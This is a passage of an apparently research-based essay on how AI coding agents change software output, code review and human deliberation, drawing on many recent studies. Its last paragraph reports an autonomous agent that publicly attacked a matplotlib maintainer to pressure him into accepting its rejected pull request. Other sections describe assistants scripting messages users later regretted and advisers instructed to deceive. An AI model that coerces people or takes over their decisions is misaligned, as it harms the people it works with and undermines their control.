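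They also argue that the new apps aren't giving people a better choice, because a growing share of them fail to find even a small audience. This goes a little too far, because if releases double while the share of apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even if they spend no more time on apps than before.

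App stores also miss software that people build for themselves, such as the bicycle shop's booking page. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody checked how well the replacements worked or how much money they saved. In US national accounts, purchased software was still gaining share in 2025. But those accounts value in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so they would miss any extra software that the same staff built with agents.

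### What merged pull requests show

Two other studies measure merged pull requests rather than releases. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users, comparing organisations that already used Cursor with others that weren't using it during the study. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz published by Cursor, reports that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default.

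Pull requests didn't get smaller, and developers didn't reverse a significantly larger share of them, so the increase probably didn't come only from splitting up work or merging bad code. The 39% is below the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents, but the two figures measure different things. Sarkar counted merged pull requests across whole organisations, where some people may have ignored the agent. Demirer and colleagues counted all the pull requests that individual adopters opened, merged or not.

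Sarkar's result is consistent with a much smaller gain in releases. LeadDev, a trade publication, points out that the requests in the study included tidying up large files, adding documentation and planning tests, jobs that often sit in a backlog. Such work can make a project easier to maintain without giving users anything new.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Hua asked whether better models increase the amount of merged work. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. Hua tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

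The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers already merged more than nine in ten, which left little room for improvement, so Hua also counted merged pull requests per week around six ordinary model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

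This result may be compatible with the jump in commits after Opus 4.5. Hua compared one week before each upgrade with one week after, which leaves little time to learn what a new model can do. The data would fit a gain of up to 10% per upgrade, and several such gains in a year could add up to a lot. Commits can also rise without any increase in pull requests, if each pull request contains more of them.

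Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. Fable 5 saved time in METR's pilot, where everyone worked on the same demanding task. Developers in Hua's study, however, chose their own work and didn't seem to pick harder tasks after an upgrade. Similarly, the shop owner would gain little from a stronger model if the current one can already build a booking page.

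The study also shows that factors other than waiting for a colleague's approval can limit how much software developers release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour. These developers may have been limited by their own time for testing or by a shortage of things worth building. In larger teams, the burden on reviewers matters more.

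### What would loosen the limit

Agents that help with later stages should raise releases more than agents that only speed up coding. There are already signs of this in autonomous agents, which raised commits by 34% but pull requests by 72% because they open pull requests themselves. An agent that also tested a change, fitted it into the next release and wrote the release notes would take over more of the work that now waits for a person.

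Code that needs less review would have a similar effect. In the model, halving the review time for each piece of code is equivalent to doubling the effort available for review. In the one-stage illustration, that would raise output from 1.24 to 2.27, far more than an unlimited supply of code could. But a team could also save that time by reviewing half as carefully, and the number of releases wouldn't show the difference.

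Organisations can also reassign staff without waiting for better AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more staff merging, releasing and maintaining software. Demirer also thinks AI can take over some approvals and other routine steps, but is less hopeful about steps that depend on technical or institutional knowledge. For example, someone still has to know that a large customer relies on an old feature that looks unused.

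None of this would help much if the main obstacle is getting people to use the software. Good software can take years to spread even when it is free. Malo and colleagues looked at installations through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on a Mac. Bruno, an open-source alternative to the developer tool Postman, had reached 54% of Postman's yearly installations by 2026, but it was older than ChatGPT. AppFlowy, an alternative to the note-taking program Notion, had reached only 2.4% of Notion's. If the apps of 2025 and 2026 gain users over the next few years, slow discovery was probably part of the problem. The bicycle shop is in a better position than most app makers because its customers already phone to book repairs.

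## What happens to code review when output grows

A colleague who reviews a pull request looks for defects and suggests improvements, but also learns how the new code works, so more than one person can repair it later. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also counts shared ownership of the code among the goals of review. A colleague who approves a change takes on some responsibility for it.

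Suppose the bicycle shop's booking page has grown into a product with its own team of developers, and one of them writes a change that lets customers move a booking. A reviewer might notice that customers can move it to a Sunday, which is a defect. They might also notice that the change has its own copy of the opening hours, which works today but will cause trouble when somebody updates only one copy. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite studies in which most of the issues reviewers raised were like the copied opening hours, in that the code worked but was hard to maintain.

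Review takes longer when there are more pull requests and when each one is larger. If N is the number of pull requests, L the number of lines in each and c the time a reviewer spends on a line, the total time is

R = N × L × c

If AI doubles both N and L, reviewing with the same care takes four times as long. Among users of the code editor Cursor, the median pull request has more than doubled in size since January 2026, according to Cursor's own figures. Each line may also take longer to review, because a reviewer has to keep more in mind when a change is large. In earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues, reviewers handled large changes less effectively and made fewer useful comments on them.

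A team that can't spend four times as long on review can add reviewers, let pull requests wait, read less carefully or have AI do some of the reading, and one company did all four.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company had several hundred engineers and did not limit their spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs of who had used Cursor and Claude Code.

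The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. After they dropped people with fewer than three active months, the sample had 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

The company reached its target in April 2026, after ten months. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests that month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Little changed when the email went out. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising as the developer accumulated more AI-written code. At April 2026 usage levels, the two effects together make output 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

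The rest of the doubling came from a rise in early 2026 that reached all developers at once. Better models or AI review tools could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, one of which was not statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

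Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This may mean that developers get better at using AI with practice, but productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so high output could partly explain heavy use. Demirer et al. thought better models caused the later gains in their data. He et al. found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three model releases, but by the last release only 36 developers had a month without AI to compare with, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

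The gain is similar in size to one at Microsoft. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) estimates that 16,223 engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. At He and colleagues' company, the gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found also occurred in old projects.

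Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, since developers were active on about one more day a month. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was.

### How the company reviewed three times as many pull requests

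The company was also growing, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the email.

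He and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts the change without writing anything, stayed at around half. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, assuming that the earlier shares describe early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
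|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

By this calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it silently, but one with twice as many to get through probably reads each one faster.

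Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but didn't need more rounds of revision. He and colleagues see this as a sign of a review backlog, though the AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison didn't account for.

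Careful review remained slow. Before volume rose, nine in ten pull requests that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time climbed to 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company recovered much better, mainly because fewer pull requests went through careful review.

### Why reverts stayed flat

The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It should have risen if the company had merged many more serious mistakes. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix something in the same repository soon after an AI-written pull request. Within a week, these developers opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were doing more work overall, with no clear sign that they were spending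 more of their effort on repairs.

An optimistic explanation is that the company lost little by reviewing less. Many of the old reviews may have prevented nothing serious, and automated reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. If so, other companies should consider reviewing less to remove the same delay.

But reverts are a crude measure of quality, because developers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level for the same developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That implies that bug fixes grew from about 14% to 20% of a developer's pull requests. Some of them may have dealt with old faults that nobody had found time for, and He and colleagues could not separate fixes to old code from fixes to new code. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

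The check on later fixes would also miss a repair made by a colleague or after more than two weeks. If reviewers mostly catch code that works but is hard to maintain, fewer reviews would slow work months or years later, but might not change the number of reverts. The flat rate is therefore decent evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weak evidence about whether it is gradually declining.

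### How many bugs automated reviewers find

The optimistic explanation depends on automated reviewers being good at finding bugs. To test this, Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from the history of 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught the bug before merging in half of the pull requests and missed it in the rest. An AI reviewer is shown the project as it was at the time, without being told there is a bug, and succeeds if one of its five most important comments identifies it.

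Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5 also caught 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that automated review helps even where people review carefully. Each review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The bicycle shop's owner could easily afford this and has no colleague who can read code, but someone would still have to judge which comments mattered.

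Yang and colleagues report that people alone found 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would have found 82.1%. Neither figure is strong evidence of how good human reviewers are, because the researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught half of them. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and it doesn't penalise false alarms.

The models did worse on larger changes and on bugs that a reviewer can't see without knowing the rest of the project. In two large private repositories at one company, where such bugs were more common, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. People were better than agents at spotting maintenance problems but worse at spotting severe bugs. The company that He and colleagues studied may therefore have replaced human reviewers with automated ones that were better at preventing reverts but worse at keeping the code easy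 to work with.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

Evidence on gradual decline comes from open-source software. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared 806 GitHub projects that had added settings files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, again using difference-in-differences. A program called SonarQube counted likely faults in each project's code every month and scored its complexity, or how hard it is for a person to follow.

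| Outcome | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%, possibly chance | Up 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no clear gain later |
| Lines added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, with no clear gain after the second |
| Warnings of likely faults | +30% | Throughout the six months that followed |
| Code complexity | +42% | Throughout the six months that followed |

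The extra speed disappeared within two months, but the extra complexity remained. Complicated code slows later work, and the researchers found this pattern in their data too. Complexity can't fully explain the lost speed, though, because by their model's coefficients it would have to roughly quadruple to cancel out the benefit of Cursor.

A likelier reason is that many developers tried Cursor and then stopped using it. Projects continued to add code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. That would also help explain why the company's gain lasted, since its developers had a target to meet, free access to the tools and, later, much better models.

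The findings on quality are less secure than those on speed. One of the study's three statistical methods showed no increase in warnings or complexity. Much of the rise came from projects getting bigger, though after accounting for growth, complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects without Cursor. The study covered tools from 2024 and 2025, and current models may write simpler code.

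Many of the projects probably had little review, since the typical one had only three contributors. Reviewers at a company might have kept some of the complicated code from being merged. But the company study didn't measure complexity or the number of warnings, so its code could have slowly deteriorated in the same way even though the revert rate stayed flat.

### Who reviews pull requests from agents

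Open-source projects do much of their work in public, so researchers can see who comments on an agent's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% had comments only from AI agents, 10% only from people and 31% from both. Only 16% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded comment from a person.

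Most pull requests get no recorded human review, whether an agent or a human wrote them. In projects that received both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. Some maintainers read a change and merge it without writing anything, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review.

The larger difference is in what people wrote. On pull requests by agents, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by humans. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by humans. These counts still overstate how much people discussed the code, because they include remarks as short as "thanks". Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the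 changes, and smaller changes would attract fewer comments.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. Code may therefore count as reviewed even though an automated review changed little in it.

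Reviewers also have less to go on when they decide how closely to read. They used to save time by trusting colleagues with a good record, but a good record means less if the colleague may not have read the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first. They paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI.

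### How much review inexperienced authors need

The expertise of the person using the agent does seem to matter for reviewers. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, studied 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with agents. They divided each person's total commits by the age of their GitHub account and split the group in half. Compared with the more active half, the less active half's pull requests

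- contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files
- received 4.52 times as many review comments
- had a 31% lower acceptance rate
- took 5.16 times as long to merge.

The absolute differences are less dramatic than the multiples. For routine upkeep, the less active half received 0.86 comments per pull request and the more active half 0.13, so many pull requests in both groups received none. Merging took 2.8 days versus 0.6.

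Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most discussed feature requests from the less active group. In one, the author kept submitting new commits to adjust a time limit, probably because they couldn't reproduce the project's test environment on their own computer. In another, the code worked but didn't fit the project's privacy rules. An agent can help a newcomer write a feature without teaching them what the project expects, so the maintainers then have to explain it.

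Commits per year are a poor measure of skill, since an expert who works mostly in private repositories would count as inexperienced. The more active half probably also includes more people working on their own projects, who can merge without much discussion. Newcomers needed more help from reviewers long before AI, and the study doesn't compare pull requests made with agents to ones written by hand. It shows that inexperienced users of agents take up more of reviewers' time than experienced ones do, but not how much of the extra time is due to the agents.

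The extra review work tends to fall on a small group. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined open-source projects after GitHub Copilot arrived and found that the most active quarter of contributors began reviewing code in more repositories, with no clear change among the rest.

### Whether people should keep reviewing

Some companies have stopped asking people to review code. Newman and colleagues quote a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *The End of Code Review* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that people reading changes on a screen are badly placed to catch an AI's mistakes, and that human review will increasingly delay delivery as agents write faster. By contrast, Debian, which maintains a widely used operating system, requires human review of every change.

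The case for automating bug-finding is getting stronger with each new model, at least where the project's rules are visible in the code. The case is weaker for the other purposes of review. An agent can explain a change to anyone who asks, but a team that never reads its code may not know what to ask when something breaks. An agent can't take responsibility for a change, so a company that drops human review has to decide who is responsible for the result.

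Newman and colleagues looked at how review is changing from the reviewers' side. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common compared their experience then and now:

| Compared with before AI-written code | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
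| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Authors can't explain a change more often | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Reviews focus more on design and purpose | 71% | 14% |

The last row could be good news, because AI can deal with small errors and leave people to consider whether a change is a good idea. But reviewers may be looking at the larger questions because they no longer have time for details. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

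Using AI to review code did not clearly solve the problem of volume. Most respondents who had an opinion thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who had used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who had not, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the first to try it. Nearly half said that at least half the time, after relying on AI, they worried their own review was too shallow. Only 9% of those invited responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

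Respondents' top choice for improving how their teams work was having authors check their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review them. This moves some of the work back to the person who saved time by using an agent. It mainly lowers c in the formula, because the reviewer no longer spends time on mistakes the author could have found. Teams can also lower L by refusing pull requests above a certain size, a practice 18% of respondents had seen in use.

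## What happens to thinking before acting

Slow production gave people a chance to find problems before the work was finished and reviewed, while they could still change the plan or drop it. When the owner of the bicycle shop hired a freelancer, building the booking page took 40 hours. The freelancer could find a gap in the description and ask about it. The price could make the owner choose between the booking page and other ideas. People whose help the owner needed, such as the freelancer or the shop's mechanic, could object.

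These benefits are easy to exaggerate. The freelancer's first version took 40 hours of work and still accepted Sunday bookings, just as the agent's did.

### What slow work contributed

Agents run into gaps too, but they often fill them without asking. The person then has to notice the gap in the finished work, and some evidence suggests that people look less carefully at that point. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a small application, with 8,621 in which it didn't. When Claude produced an artifact, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

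The same users did more thinking at the start. Anthropic found them 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. Some may also have tested the artifact outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it. The differences are small, and nobody compared these users with people who waited a week for a freelancer.

The claim that cost forces people to choose has better support. In the app stores, releases rose steeply while total use stayed flat, as one would expect if people now build things that nobody wanted enough to pay for. The evidence on task substitution also supports the claim. But cost filters out expensive ideas whether or not they are bad, and some of the jobs that JetBrains employees would have put off without an agent were surely worth doing. Without that filter, people have to judge ideas on their merits, and AI did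 little to help with that at Procter & Gamble or among the weaker Kenyan businesses.

The loss of colleagues' objections is the hardest of the three to measure. AI can replace part of what a colleague contributes, as it did at Procter & Gamble. People can also ask an agent to object, as one developer did by telling it to challenge a proposal, but those who most need an objection are probably the least likely to ask for one. A freelancer who thinks the plan is foolish, by contrast, may object without being asked, and can refuse the job.

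### How often people follow wrong answers

If AI does more of the work before a decision, it matters a lot whether people examine its output. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as an accountant does with a calculator. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, applies the distinction to programming. A developer who offloads still takes responsibility for the answer, while one who surrenders feels there is nothing left to check.

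Shaw and Nave tested this with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 could freely consult a GPT-4o chat assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on about half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

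The 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The effect on accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71% right when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give a wrong one. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. Someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to ask a colleague about it.

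Relying on the assistant was still better than nothing on average. If q is the share of questions on which the assistant is right, and people rely on it in the same way whatever q is, then access to it raises accuracy when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8, or q > 0.36

An assistant that is right more than about 36% of the time would therefore help. The one in the experiment was right about half the time, and a current model without hidden instructions would do far better. Shaw and Nave point out that it can be sensible to defer to a better reasoner. But a person who never checks can't tell when the assistant is wrong, and some mistakes do much more harm than a wrong answer on a test.

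In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds to answer each question. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| Condition | Right answers without the assistant | Wrong advice followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 75% |
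| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 72% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42% | 80% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64% | 58% |

The time limit made people worse at answering the questions and at correcting wrong advice, but no more likely to follow it. Across the three experiments, people given wrong advice rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time without a time limit and 6% of the time with one.

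Payment and feedback together raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still followed most of it. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of everything. People who trusted AI less, did better on a short intelligence test or enjoyed hard thinking were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

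Shaw and Nave count anyone who follows a wrong answer as having surrendered, but some of them may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The experiments show that people often fail to catch errors, but are weaker evidence that people stop thinking.

### Why feedback matters

Because payment and feedback always came together, the third experiment can't show which of them helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback without adding payment. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

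When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful adviser more. Across the experiments, it persuaded them 67% of the time, while the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 21%. Without feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. People couldn't tell from the conversations alone which kind of adviser they had.

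Feedback had limits too. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had been especially unsure about. Even when participants knew their adviser had been wrong four times in a row, it persuaded 61% of them. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

The adviser, which ran on GPT-4.5, had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to invent facts, so people may find an ordinary assistant's mistakes easier to resist. But the finding on feedback helps explain which errors go unnoticed when an agent builds something. The shop owner knows at once from a crash that the agent got something wrong. If the agent recommends the wrong price for a brake repair, the owner may see only a slow month, which could have several causes.

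Explaining the AI's answer doesn't reduce over-reliance by itself, according to research reviewed in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). In experiments cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), prompting people to deliberate did reduce it, though people liked those versions less. Making it more worthwhile to check the answer also helped.

### Acting on an assistant's words

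Many real decisions depend on what a person values, unlike test questions, which have right answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which an assistant had taken over such decisions. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

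The third kind, action distortion, is the most directly relevant to the step from intention to action. A conversation has the potential for it when the user largely hands over actions that express their values. Anthropic's summary of the study reports mild potential in about 1 in 47 conversations, moderate in 1 in 113, and severe in 1 in 6,000. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild. In severe cases, people handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

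Most often, Claude wrote a complete script. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and advised them how many hours to wait before sending the message. Many replied with something like "perfect" or "I'll send this" and soon came back to ask for the next message.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had acted against their own values as a result. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.016% to 0.021%), or about one in 5,600. In a cluster of about 50 of these, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the other person had blocked them or that a conflict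 had got worse.

The one in 5,600 figure counts only cases where someone acted on an assistant's words, for example by sending a message, and then told Claude they regretted it. People certainly act on an assistant's words much more often than that. The figure is also probably a lower bound on regret, because it leaves out people who regretted acting but never told Claude. It depends on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. In tests of the method, over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

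User ratings suggest why people might not notice the problem in time. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favorably. An assistant trained to win approval in the moment could therefore learn to take over decisions that people will later wish they had made themselves.

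The study doesn't show that speed caused the regret, because it had no comparison group without an assistant. People also sent messages they regretted long before AI, sometimes with a friend's help. Still, writing a difficult message yourself gives you time to notice that it sounds wrong or isn't worth sending, while someone who pastes in a script has to deliberately stop to think about it.

The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with roughly 1% on business and finance and almost none on software. The shop owner runs little risk of this kind when asking for a booking page, but asking for a letter that dismisses the mechanic is closer to the conversations people regretted.

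### Developers who delegate and still decide

People can hand over a lot of work and still think about it. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new rather than fixing a bug, and all eleven controlled the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, and those who let the agent draft one revised it. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical developer asked for about two steps per message.

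They checked the code more closely when they knew the field. All nine who used an agent to write code in their own field reviewed every change. The three who worked outside their field didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched what the agent was doing and tested the results. Two of them stopped it from installing extra software. The last of the 13 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how an unfamiliar project fitted together.

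This control didn't rule out large time savings. One of the nine said that moving a project to a different framework had taken three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and that he didn't think anyone had found a bug since.

In the survey, 12 developers said agents were unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions, and none said they were suitable. Opinions differed more on high-level planning, which 13 considered suitable for agents and 23 unsuitable. Some developers who used agents for planning wanted a partner to argue with rather than a finished plan. One said the back-and-forth helped avoid blind spots.

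These developers had advantages that the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments mostly lacked. They usually knew the subject, could run the program to see whether it worked, and were responsible for the result. The last two resemble the feedback and payment that made people better at rejecting wrong answers. The bicycle shop's owner has the same advantages when judging opening hours and prices, but not when judging whether customers' telephone numbers are safe.

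The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. The 13 developers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful. The survey went to people active in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% responded. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of vibe coders, fewer than half of the professionals said they always check the code. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure whether control produced better software, and the agents they observed date from 2025. As agents make fewer mistakes, reading every change will seem less worthwhile, and developers may well stop doing it. The study shows that people can delegate work and still think it through, at least if they are experienced, but not that they usually do.

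### Trying an idea instead of guessing

Faster execution can also improve deliberation. Much of the thinking people did before a slow project was guesswork. The shop owner had to describe the booking page before seeing one and pay for it before learning whether customers would use it. If a prototype takes an hour, the owner can try the idea first and then think about what happened.

People are often poor at judging ideas in advance. The investors in Csaszar and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same business plan, and the ratings in Ju and Aral's experiment only weakly predicted how many people clicked on an advertisement. A trial would probably have settled either question better than more discussion.

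A cheap trial can also rescue an idea that a careful person would have dropped. Suppose the shop owner is thinking of collecting bicycles from customers' homes. A van would cost $10,000 for the first year. The service would bring in $25,000 if it caught on and nothing if it didn't, and the owner puts the chance of success at one in four. Going ahead is worth

0.25 × $25,000 − $10,000 = −$3,750

so the owner should forget about it. But an agent could make a simple page for the service in an hour. The owner could show it to some regular customers, explain that it is a test, and collect a few bicycles in a borrowed van. If this costs $200 and reliably shows whether the service would catch on, the plan is worth

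0.25 × ($25,000 − $10,000) − $200 = $3,550

because the owner pays for the van only if the trial succeeds. The owner has replaced a guess with information that no amount of thinking could have supplied. Real trials are less reliable than this one, and regular customers may be too polite to say that they wouldn't pay.

Developers already seem to use agents in this way. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 12 respondents called agents suitable for prototypes or small projects, seven called them suitable for exploring alternatives or experimenting, and nobody disagreed. All eight who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work considered agents unsuitable for it. These are opinions about what agents do well, and they don't prove that people with prototypes make better decisions.

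A prototype can also narrow people's thinking. Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed vibe coding in which some people became fixed on one design and others kept sending the same request, hoping for a better result. And trying something out helps only if its faults show up during the trial. An hour with the booking page will show whether the calendar works, but not whether the page will still be easy to change in two years. People may be more likely to miss that kind of problem in a polished prototype, if they question finished-looking work less.

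The argument is strongest when a trial is cheap, private and reversible. A page with invented customers on the owner's laptop meets all three conditions, and the owner can delete it if it doesn't work. The argument fails when the trial affects other people. Suppose the owner publishes the collection page without saying that it is a test, and 40 customers each lose half a day waiting for a van that never comes. If half a day is worth $100 to each of them, the trial costs them $4,000 in total, more than the $3,550 it is worth to the owner. The owner's calculation leaves out the customers' loss and still shows a gain, so it gives the owner no reason to cancel the trial.

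Someone with an AI agent can send a speculative pull request to a stranger's open-source project in minutes, leaving much of the work to the maintainer. An autonomous agent can do more harm. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an agent's pull request. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision.

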